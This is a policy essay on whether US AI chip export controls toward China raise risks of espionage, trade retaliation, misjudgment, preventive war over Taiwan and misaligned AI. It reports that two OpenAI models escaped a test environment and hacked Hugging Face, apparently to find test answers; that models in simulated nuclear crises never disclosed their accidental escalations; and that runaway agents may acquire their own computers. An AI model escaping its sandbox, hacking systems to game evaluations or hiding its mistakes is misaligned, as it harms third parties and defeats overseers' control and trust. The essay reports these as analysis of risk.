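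Altering answers in this way is much milder than breaking into a Chinese laboratory to damage its work, which some strategists want to threaten as a deterrent. It happens on the American company's own computers, and the user can avoid it by not copying. But altered answers could end up in a Chinese model and affect whatever runs on it. If such a model later failed in a hospital or a power station, Beijing might suspect sabotage, and the published advice would make an American denial harder to believe. Chinese companies may well find some of the tampering, since the agencies report that they already check the answers they collect for signs of it.

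### Retaliation through minerals

Trade retaliation is often easier to link to the controls than espionage is, because Beijing announces its countermeasures. China dominates the supply of several minerals used in chips and weapons, including 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China also controls much of the supply of rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces how the US and Chinese governments responded to each other during 2025, and Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) covers the steps before and after.

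| Date | American step | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Wider controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Very high tariffs | Export controls on seven rare earths |
| May 2025 | Clarified rules on Huawei's Ascend chips | Halt to all rare earth exports |
| September to October 2025 | Export controls on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Rare earth rules that also cover goods made abroad |
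| November 2026 | Licences for remote access to chips | Threat of countermeasures, with the minerals ban still suspended |

Three of China's five responses followed chip rules. Of the other two, the April 2025 controls were a response to tariffs, and the October 2025 rules were a response to an extension of export controls well beyond chips. Critics who blame the whole cycle on the chip controls therefore overstate their case.

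The halt in May 2025 hurt buyers everywhere, and Washington responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and ethane. In a June settlement, China agreed to license rare earth exports, and the United States lifted its new restrictions and allowed licensed sales of the H20 again. Retaliation had helped China regain access to a chip, which gives Beijing a reason to try it again. *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026) describes a truce that followed another round that autumn and rested on a tacit bargain that China would keep minerals flowing while Washington held off new technology curbs.

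The remote-access rule of 16 November 2026 strained that bargain. The next day China's Commerce Ministry said the country would take countermeasures "if the US persists", The Straits Times reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. But a week later the ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. Nvidia had reinstated Huang as chief executive the day before, with President Trump's help, but no evidence links the two decisions. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was "having some patience" while American agencies decided what to do, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

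The suspension of the minerals ban ends about three weeks before the deadline for existing data centres to obtain licences, so Beijing will have to decide whether to reinstate the ban before it knows how much rented compute its companies will lose. Washington also announced plans for a 20% tariff on China on 25 November. If the ban returns, it may again be difficult to tell how much the chip rules contributed.

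Trade retaliation is probably less dangerous than cyber retaliation. Nobody will mistake a refused export licence for the start of a military attack, and officials can grant it later. As long as Beijing can hurt the United States this way, it has less need to answer chip controls by hacking. But a long cut-off of exports could slow American weapons production and make Washington feel more vulnerable in a crisis.

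### What free sale would change

Unrestricted sales would remove one reason to steal, because a company that can buy Nvidia's best chips has less need for a stolen design. A government that wants its own chip industry would still value the secrets. The break-ins at semiconductor firms in 2015 and 2016 show that access to American chips did not end the spying.

There would still be a reason to take American models if the controls were loosened. American laboratories would probably still be ahead because they spend much more, and copying a finished model would still cost less than repeating the research behind it. Sun, who argues that tighter controls feed the cycle, also thinks that looser ones would give Chinese companies better hardware and leave in place the subsidies that reward copying.

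More chips would also make a stolen model more useful. Unrestricted sales might add 3.4 million H100-equivalents to China's supply each year, which could run nearly 100,000 more copies of a stolen model the size of Kimi K3.

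## How separate AI industries could make each side misjudge the other

Countries learn about each other's AI industries through trade and joint research. A chip supplier finds out roughly how much computing power its customers have, and researchers who meet at conferences find out what their counterparts are trying to build. Critics of the controls argue that each government loses this knowledge as the two AI industries separate, and has to guess how capable the other's models are. In a crisis over Taiwan, each government might then believe that its AI gave it an advantage, and reject a settlement that it would have accepted if it had known the truth.

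Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review that the most important factor could be a belief in Beijing or Washington that the other side is ahead. He expects that without dialogue and openness, misunderstanding will become the main risk of AI development.

Some supporters of the controls accept part of this. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that a technologically autonomous China poses "a greater risk of strategic surprise". He still favours the controls because he thinks China would eventually have stopped depending on Western technology anyway. If he is right, the controls have at most hastened the loss of knowledge.

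### Why governments that misjudge each other may fight

The critics' argument resembles a well-known theory of war by the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why rational governments ever fight, since both would do better to agree on the likely result in advance and avoid the damage. He imagined two people dividing $100, each of whom can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives them more than that. But if both feel certain they would win, fighting seems worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

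The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let the stakes be worth 1, and let pA be the chance of winning that country A gives itself and pB the chance that country B gives A. The costs of war to each, as a share of the stakes, are cA and cB. A will accept nothing below pA − cA, and B will concede nothing above pB + cB. No peaceful bargain exists if A's minimum is higher than B's maximum, which happens when

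pA − pB > cA + cB.

In words, the disagreement about who would win has to be larger than the total cost of the war. The table shows the calculation for three cases.

| Case | pA | pB | cA + cB | A's minimum | B's maximum | Bargain possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large disagreement | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.55 | No |
| Smaller disagreement | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Yes |
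| Smaller disagreement, cheaper war | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.54 | No |

Better information can move two countries from the first case to the second by narrowing the disagreement from 0.3 to 0.2. Separation could also matter by lowering the cost of fighting, as the third case shows. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, says in the US-China Business Council's *Assessing the US-China Tech Competition* that integrated supply chains deter war because countries need each other economically. In Fearon's terms, trade raises the cost of fighting, which leaves room for a bargain even when the two sides disagree. But chips are a small part of trade between the United States and China, so controls on chips alone would lower that cost much less than the table shows. Eoyang also concedes that the controls might make sense if a short lead in AI could settle the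 contest permanently.

Fearon thought that governments fail to correct each other's misjudgments before a war because each has reasons to bluff or to hide its capabilities. Ignorance alone would not explain a war, since the two sides could share what they know. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan repeatedly offered a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, and Russia refused. The Japanese could not correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about Japan's army, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

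Governments have the same problem with AI, especially in cyber operations. If Washington told Beijing about a flaw that an American model had found in China's power grid, Chinese engineers would repair it. Both governments would therefore hide their most useful capabilities even if the two industries were fully integrated. Trade and research contacts can help only with capabilities that governments cannot hide or do not bother to hide.

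The condition also doesn't establish how often the lack of a bargain leads to war. In a 1999 reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Governments that agree about who is stronger can still fight if one misjudges the other's willingness to fight or fears it will be weaker in future.

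### Why a rival's AI is hard to judge

Satellites can count missile silos and warships, and they can photograph data centres. But *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that it is far harder to tell from a distance which algorithms the computers run or what the resulting models can do. Even the number of chips is uncertain, since the high end of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total is more than twice the low end.

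Tests of the models also give different results, with estimates of how far Chinese models trail in cyber skills ranging from about four to eight months, depending on the model and the test. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls such assessments imprecise and often wrong, and adds that a country may enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival's hackers are already inside its systems. The best models may also be secret. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview while withholding it from the public, but a company or government could choose not to disclose that a model exists.

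Foreign observers can also misread what a company's success means for a state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, although the company is based in London and the program played a game. That assumption became more reasonable in 2025, when the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

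The best-known misreading in the other direction came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. The release shocked Silicon Valley and Washington, where many had expected the controls to keep Chinese developers further behind. Separation had little to do with the surprise. DeepSeek had used H800 chips sold by the American company Nvidia, which the 2022 rules allowed. Americans had also been able to examine V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, since its publication in late 2024, but most still underestimated the company.

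Some observers then made the opposite mistake of concluding that clever engineering had made large numbers of chips unnecessary. Rasser called DeepSeek's engineering impressive but said that developers at the frontier need both efficiency and raw computing power. DeepSeek's later failure to train R2 on Huawei's chips supports his view. An American official who trusted the general view before January 2025 would have underestimated the threat, and one who afterwards believed that chips mattered much less would have overestimated it. Both needed a better understanding of what Chinese laboratories had already published more than they needed greater access to those laboratories.

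### When nobody knows who attacked

Governments can misjudge a rival's actions as well as its strength. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the tests. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reported it to the FBI without knowing who or what was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). CNAS (2026) noted that the damage was limited.

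The attack on Hugging Face took place on 9–13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an AI agent had carried out the intrusion, but the company did not know which model the agent was using. It learned that OpenAI was responsible only the following week, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. For at least a week, Hugging Face could not rule out that a foreign state was behind the attack.

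Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Washington Post that if the model had been Chinese, people would have considered the intrusion "an act of cyberwarfare". Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes her and describes how a similar accident could lead to a world war. Such a war would take several further mistakes, since governments have put up with a lot of deliberate hacking without going to war. The danger would be greater if an agent disrupted a power grid or a military network during a crisis.

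Investigators can find the machine that carried out an attack without learning whether a government ordered it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three questions: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI owned the system and had started it, but nobody had ordered an attack. If a Chinese agent escaped control in the same way, Washington might be able to answer the first two questions but not the third, because no public record documents who in China's security services and armed forces authorises cyberattacks. Beijing would deny giving the order whether or not it had, so a denial alone would be weak evidence.

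*Signals in the Noise* (2026) explains that investigators can at first trace a runaway agent to the laboratory that built it, but this becomes harder as the agent acquires its own computers. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear attack, where satellites detect launches and forensic scientists can analyse the material, so no attacker can expect to stay hidden.

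Handing crisis decisions to AI could make such accidents more dangerous. In 18 of Payne's 21 simulated nuclear crises, at least one random accident made a model's move more escalatory than the one it had chosen. The models were informed of their own accidents and prompted to consider telling the opponent, but Payne found that none ever explained that an escalation was unintended. They also tended to treat a rival's accidents as deliberate. Human leaders make that mistake too, but they have a stronger motive to explain their own accidents.

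It is less clear that separate industries would make wrong attribution more likely. OpenAI admitted responsibility to another American company, which it could contact easily and which had little reason to suspect a trick. A Chinese laboratory might have no contact in the United States and might need its government's permission to make such an admission, although the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up an "incident line" for such cases. Washington might find it easier to check records from a data centre in a third country than from one in China, which is a modest argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

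The Hugging Face case also shows a benefit of open access to Chinese models. American models refused to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) warns that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived the company of this defence. However, the chip controls do not ban Chinese models, and they had not prevented Z.ai from releasing this one.

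A government's own AI can also mislead it. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board the ship when a closer review exposed the error. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) and Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* both draw on CNN's reporting. CNN's sources said the intelligence "almost started a war". The mistake would have happened whether or not the US sold chips to China.

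### What outsiders can learn from chips, rentals and open models

A chip seller knows how many chips a customer ordered, but not necessarily what the customer does with them. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales does not require buyers to report what they train. Sellers learn even less about military projects, because PLA units often disguised their purchases. Most public knowledge of those projects comes from the PLA's own requests and contracts, which researchers can read whether the chips come from Nvidia or Huawei.

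Washington could attach more conditions to sales. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make companies check where their exported chips are, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Such checks could show that a chip had moved from a company's data centre to a military base, but not that the company was doing military work on its own premises. China would also have to let the chips in, and it will be less willing to do so the more they reveal. Its regulator already suspected a backdoor in the H20.

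Legal sales make China's chips easier to count. In ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimates, the top of the range is about 1.4 times the bottom for legal imports, 2 times for chips made in China, 3 times for chips rented abroad and nearly 7 times for smuggled chips. This supports the argument in Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* that limited sales would preserve some "visibility". But it also implies that a Chinese industry supplied by its own factories would be easier to measure than one supplied by smugglers. The controls may therefore reduce American knowledge of China's chip supply most while Chinese companies still depend on smuggling.

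Outside estimates of rented chips vary more than estimates of Chinese production, because rental contracts are private. Rented chips still seem easier to monitor in one respect, since the operator knows its tenants and often needs American licences. Monitoring foreign data centres is unlikely to uncover military secrets if Triolo is right that sensitive data stays in China, but it can show the capacity of the civilian laboratories whose models the PLA adopts.

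The November 2026 rule could increase or reduce this knowledge. Washington learns from every licence application who wants to rent a large cluster and where. But if officials refuse most applications, the work may move to China, or to sites too small to need a licence.

Even with the controls in force, open-weight releases have provided much of the information that critics fear losing. Anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, so the American and British institutes could measure Kimi K3's skill at cyberattacks soon after its release surprised Washington. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told The Cipher Brief that 17 of the top 20 models on open platforms are Chinese.

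A released model gives outsiders only partial information. Foreign Policy in Focus' *The AI Attack Was American but the Defense Was Chinese* notes that Z.ai published GLM-5.2's parameters but not its training data or code. Outsiders also can't learn from a release how many chips a laboratory has, how the PLA has adapted the model, or what the laboratory is keeping back. Chinese companies could also stop publishing, especially if their models became valuable enough to keep secret.

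Beijing has a harder time assessing American models than Washington has assessing Chinese ones, because it can buy access to most American models but cannot examine their parameters. American companies keep their models closed to protect their business and prevent misuse, and they would still do so if Washington lifted the chip controls. Triolo proposes that the whole industry publish model parameters. That would let each government examine the other's best models, but it would also let any hacker obtain a copy of a model like Mythos.

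Talks are an alternative that requires neither side to sell chips or publish models. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, supports them because they give Washington "visibility" into China's successes and failures. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her view and notes that concern about AI grew in both capitals after Mythos appeared. Knowing more about a rival's AI can therefore also cause alarm, a risk that *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* acknowledges.

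### A clear lead or near-equality

Supporters of the controls can also use Fearon's argument to defend them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as part of a strategy to push China back as far as possible while the United States moves ahead. If the gap grows so wide that nobody can doubt who is stronger, the two governments have less to disagree about.

As a rough illustration, suppose that each country's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two countries' combined computing power, and that their estimates of the American advantage differ by a factor of two. If Washington thinks it has seven times China's compute and Beijing thinks it has three and a half times, they put the American chance of winning at 0.88 and 0.78 respectively, a difference of about 0.10. If Washington thinks it has twice as much and Beijing thinks they are equal, the estimates are 0.67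 and 0.50, a difference of 0.17. If the two sides' war costs total 0.15, a bargain that both prefer to war exists in the first case but not in the second, because the disagreement there exceeds the costs.

Having more chips does not give a country a proportional advantage in war. The controls widen the gap in computing power much more than the gap in what the best models can do, and nobody knows how much either gap would matter in a real conflict. Sarah Kreps, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, has argued that faster progress towards AGI could make the strategic situation clearer and more stable. The same paper expects a race to increase secrecy, which would have the opposite effect.

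A country can also overestimate its lead. In 1904 most European observers agreed with the Russians that Japan was much weaker, and Russia's confidence was a main reason it refused to compromise. A large American lead in chips could encourage similar confidence in Washington, which would be misplaced if Chinese engineers had quietly found a way to do the same work with far fewer chips.

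## Fear of falling behind, preventive attack and Taiwan

A clear American lead might end the disagreement about who is stronger, but it would also give China a reason to fear falling further behind. Governments can go to war because they expect to be weaker later, even if both sides agree about their strength today. During the 1930s Britain became surer of what Hitler wanted, which made war more likely because he wanted more than Britain would concede. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses this case to show that better information cannot prevent every war. The dialogue and open models that critics of the chip controls favour could add to the danger if they convinced Beijing that it was falling behind for good.

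### Why a weakening state might attack first

A country that is about to become much stronger than its rival would rather promise to treat the rival well later than fight a war. But nothing can make it keep the promise once it is stronger, and the rival knows this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Fearon identified it as a cause of war separate from misjudged strength.

Powell gives a condition for when the weakening state prefers to fight. Let Δ be the amount by which its chance of winning will fall, and let *d* be the share of the stakes that a war would destroy. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the weakening one attacks when

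Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose China has a 40% chance of winning a war now and expects only a 20% chance later, and a war would destroy a tenth of the stakes. If the stakes are worth 1 in total, fighting now is worth 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 to China. If China waits, the United States will be able to get 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 by fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves China at most 0.28. Washington would gladly promise China 0.36 permanently, because it would keep 0.64, while a war today would give it only 0.54. But it would demand more once it could win 0.72 by force, so China attacks now. If the war destroyed a fifth of the stakes, fighting now would be worth 0.32 to China and waiting 0.36, so China would wait.

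| Share of the stakes a war destroys | Fall in the chance of winning needed for an attack |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | more than 11 points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 30% | more than 43 points |
| 50% or more | no fall is large enough |

China's chance of winning also cannot fall below zero. If it is 40% today, it can fall by at most 40 percentage points, and the condition cannot hold if a war would destroy about 29% or more of the stakes.

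A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, so two nuclear powers should never fight for this reason if they expect any war to turn nuclear, but they might still risk a limited war. If a conventional war would destroy 5% of the stakes and had a 10% chance of becoming a nuclear war that destroyed everything, the expected loss would be 14.5%, and a fall of 17 points would be enough to justify an attack. With a 30% chance of nuclear war, the fall would have to be 50 points.

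Powell's model assumes that a war permanently settles the dispute. Bombing or hacking a data centre would cost much less than a war, but the victim could rebuild it, so the attacker would gain only time.

### How the controls change each country's fears

Chip controls lead China to expect a weaker position later, which makes a preventive attack more attractive to it. They also make the United States less afraid that China will overtake it, which reduces the American incentive to attack.

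Suppose that China's chance of winning a war is 35% today, and that a war would destroy 8% of the stakes, so that a state has enough reason to attack if it expects its chance of winning to fall by 9 points. If free sale of chips would raise China's chance to 45%, the United States would have a motive to attack, because its own chance would fall by 10 points. If strict controls would lower China's chance to 25%, China would have the motive. Controls that kept it near 35% would remove both motives. In this model, controls are safest when they only offset a Chinese gain and dangerous when they go much further.

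China would probably trail the United States even without the controls, because its companies have far less to spend. That suggests the controls raise Chinese fears more than they reduce American ones. But China's compute may be a poor guide to American fears, since Kimi K3 alarmed American officials even though its developer had far fewer chips than its American rivals.

Beijing has not acted as if a chip shortage would decide its future. In 2026 it blocked deliveries of Nvidia's H200 after Washington had agreed to the sale. Either it doubts that the next few years of AI will be decisive, or it trusts Huawei to close the gap. In both cases it has reason to wait. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) explains that in models like Powell's, rising states want peace because time is on their side. If Chinese chipmaking does catch up, though, Washington could come to fear falling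 behind as the advantage it spent years building begins to shrink.

Washington could try to calm Beijing by promising to sell it chips in future, but that promise would be hard to believe after Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. In theory, the chips could make some promises binding. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding to each AI chip a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chip had done and limit what it could do later. They suggest that such chips could support guarantees about the balance of power, but think that existing commercial designs would probably not be secure enough and that suspicious governments might insist on designing a new one together. Their suspicion would be hard to overcome, since China's internet regulator already suspected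 a backdoor in an ordinary Nvidia chip.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Halving China's compute might lengthen the American lead by about three months. With most technologies, three extra months would hardly change who would win a war. But they could matter a great deal if AI systems began improving themselves so fast that the leading country gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others. Most arguments that the controls could provoke a war depend on this possibility, because a small delay would then cause a large and sudden shift in power.

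Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to such an advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes fears that a far more capable AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025), Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Other researchers expect spies to erase any lead before its owner could use it. But a government that wrongly believed its nuclear weapons were at risk might still be quick to use them in a crisis.

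Triolo worries less about whether the advantage is real than about what governments might do if they believe in it. He writes in The Cairo Review that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first raised the idea while discussing whether AI research should be open, and that American officials later applied it to competition with China. He expects that as the leading companies approach AGI, nobody will know how close they are. Each government might decide that the race had come down to one or two companies and give them most of its computing power, which would make them targets. It might then consider hacking or bombing the data centres where the other side trains its best models. Triolo argues that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered.

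In Triolo's account of how fear could spread, the talk of dominance matters more than the chip rules. Washington could drop that talk and keep the controls, or lift the controls while its companies kept promising AGI. Triolo thought in 2025 that Chinese officials knew of the idea but had probably not thought through what it implied. He also agreed with critics who say that popular race scenarios portray national leaders as too careless about the strategic balance. The controls still make the talk more believable, since some supporters defend them as a way to win a race that only one country can win.

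### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed managing this fear through deterrence. They argued that a country seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covertly disrupting its training runs and, if that failed, by physically attacking its data centres. If rivals could always do this, no country would gain by trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

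The same strategy supports controls on chips. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, explains that besides the threat of sabotage, the strategy includes using AI to make the United States more competitive and keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors. Chip controls serve the last aim, as uranium controls do, because terrorists may not respond to threats but still need the chips or uranium. The threat of sabotage applies to great powers, which can be deterred but cannot easily be denied the technology. The strategy can therefore allow an American lead in ordinary AI while ruling out an attempt to turn that lead into a monopoly on superintelligence.

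The two parts of the strategy work less well together when the chip controls target China. China can hack American data centres without matching American computing power, but the controls limit how many AI agents its hackers can run. This weakens the threat that the strategy relies on to restrain Washington. The faster the American lead grows, the sooner Beijing would also have to decide whether to carry out that threat.

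Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in April 2025 that mutual sabotage would probably not work. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND paper by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), also examines the proposal. A later essay by a RAND researcher, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, gives several reasons why the threat is not credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither could expect to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point in AI development at which to attack.

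Delaney reviewed the debate in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025). He thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI took months or years to become overwhelmingly powerful. A sudden breakthrough could leave China too little warning, but he would be surprised by one because progress has been fairly steady. He also doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival intervened, partly because a country can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks. If he is right, China has less need to sabotage American projects early, and extending the American lead by three months is unlikely to be decisive.

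A different proposal, which Hatz attributes to Baum and colleagues, would protect AI data centres by threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacked them. This would make a preventive strike riskier for the attacker, whereas MAIM depends on governments being willing to launch one.

### How likely an attack is

The most systematic study of preventive attack is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that push governments towards such attacks and apply them to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. It also finds that a country would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

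This second finding implies that if the controls work and the United States reaches AGI first, the United States would be the more likely attacker, because it would have a monopoly to defend as Chinese laboratories caught up. The controls could make an attack on those laboratories less tempting by giving Washington a peaceful way to delay them. They could also make Washington so used to its monopoly that losing it seemed intolerable.

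Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, uses the RAND study to describe a dilemma for people who advise governments: explaining how much power AI could bring may make leaders more willing to attack.

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung take the danger of war seriously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* but give reasons to doubt it. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and they expect many leaders to dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not end a rival's programme. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous, and they find it hard to imagine a government taking that risk to stop work that looks harmless.

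They do not think these reasons are conclusive. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to stop the Soviet Union from basing missiles in Cuba, and a government might run a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Their first reason for doubt may also be weaker now, because concern about AI grew in both Washington and Beijing after Anthropic announced Mythos.

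An attack therefore seems unlikely at present, and chip controls alone give neither country much reason to launch one. The risk could rise quickly if AI progress sped up and one side came to believe that a few months would decide the outcome. Washington can reduce that risk without deciding whether to sell chips. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making American AI more resilient and preparing to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can withstand whatever course the technology takes. In Powell's terms, this reduces how far a government expects to fall if its rival pulls ahead.

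### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for fear about AI to lead to war, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. That claim is much older than the AI industry, and Beijing would weigh many things besides chips before attacking. The controls could affect its decision in three ways.

The controls reduce the harm China would do to itself by disrupting Taiwan's chip factories, because they make China less dependent on those factories. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that about two thirds of the compute available to Chinese users came from imported, smuggled or rented chips, most of them made by TSMC. China could lose access to the rented chips on the first day of a war. The November 2026 rule on remote access may end access to many of them in peacetime, which would leave China with less to lose. The effect is limited,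 because China also buys huge numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and machinery, which the controls don't cover, and a war would cut off much of its other trade.

The controls also raise the value of seizing or disabling Taiwan's chip factories. Seizing them would be unlikely to give China many advanced chips soon after an invasion, however, because the factories need a constant supply of foreign parts, chemicals and software, along with engineers willing to work there.

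Disabling the factories is easier, and it would hurt the United States more. Nvidia's output is far larger than Huawei's, and most of it depends on Taiwan. Without that output, the American lead in compute would nearly stop growing, but the chips already in American data centres would keep running. On the estimates given earlier, Huawei would need roughly 15 years at its 2026 rate of production to bring China level with the compute that the United States had in April 2026, even if none of its chips wore out. An attack on the factories could therefore keep China from falling further behind, but for years it would not help China catch up. Such an attack would make most sense to a government that expected the next generation of chips to bring a decisive advantage.

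The third effect is that the controls may make war less likely by slowing China's armed forces. The PLA has asked for decision aids and simulations that need many chips, and it might hesitate to invade without these tools. But an invasion depends mainly on ships, missiles and trained troops, and the controls hardly affect the small AI models that guide drones. The delay is therefore unlikely to determine whether China could take Taiwan.

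The first two effects raise the risk of war and the third lowers it slightly, so the controls probably make Taiwan slightly less safe. The size of the effect depends on whether Beijing thinks the chips made in Taiwan will decide China's future. Unrestricted sales would give China more to lose from a war, but they would also strengthen the PLA and would not remove Beijing's claim to the island.

### The oil embargo of 1941

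Critics who fear that the controls could provoke a war often compare them with the American oil embargo on Japan. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that such embargoes can be dangerous because trade keeps a dependent country peaceful only while it expects the trade to continue. If it expects others to cut it off, it foresees its own decline, and its dependence becomes a reason to fight.

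Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. Washington restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap iron in 1940, and in July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, it froze Japan's assets. The freeze soon stopped nearly all oil shipments. Japan had stored enough oil for perhaps two years, or less in a major war, and every month of delay left its navy weaker. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

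The United States has also widened its controls on China step by step, from chips and chipmaking machines to memory and then to rented computing power. If the Chinese government expects the next control to hurt more than the last, it has some of the motive Copeland describes.

Monteiro and Debs, however, point out that his theory leaves a gap. If a state fights early because it expects a later war on worse terms, its reason for expecting that later war still has to be explained. Japan and Germany also fit poorly into Powell's model, since both were weak but rising states that should have preferred to wait. Monteiro and Debs therefore argue that a theory of war has to explain how the international economy affects a country's growth, because a rising country may stop rising if others can deny it what it needs.

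Several differences weaken the comparison with the 1941 oil embargo on Japan. A navy burns its oil, but a chip keeps working for years, so a chip embargo slows the growth of China's computing power without shutting down what it already has. China can also make some chips itself, while Japan had very little oil. Japan could hope to capture oilfields and use them, but China could not count on running Taiwan's chip factories. Japan was already fighting a large war in China and would have had to give up its conquests there to get the oil back. Neither Japan nor the United States had nuclear weapons in 1941.

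The most important difference may be that Japan's leaders believed they had only months to choose between war and retreat before their fuel ran low, while Beijing can wait to see whether Huawei's factories improve. The two situations would be much more alike if Chinese leaders decided AGI was imminent, because they might then believe they too had only months to act.

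## Whether the controls make misaligned AI more or less likely

Supporters of the controls argue that a longer American lead gives developers time to make their systems safe before a rival can overtake them. Critics say the controls intensify a race in which both sides cut corners on safety. The danger is that an AI system will pursue aims nobody intended. A large enough accident of this kind would harm both countries, whichever one built the system.

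### Using a lead to buy time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the controls in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all people would require millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he argued, both countries would have such AI. Otherwise only the United States and its allies would have it for a while, and they might make their lead permanent by using AI to build better AI. The essay was about military dominance and did not mention time for safety work.

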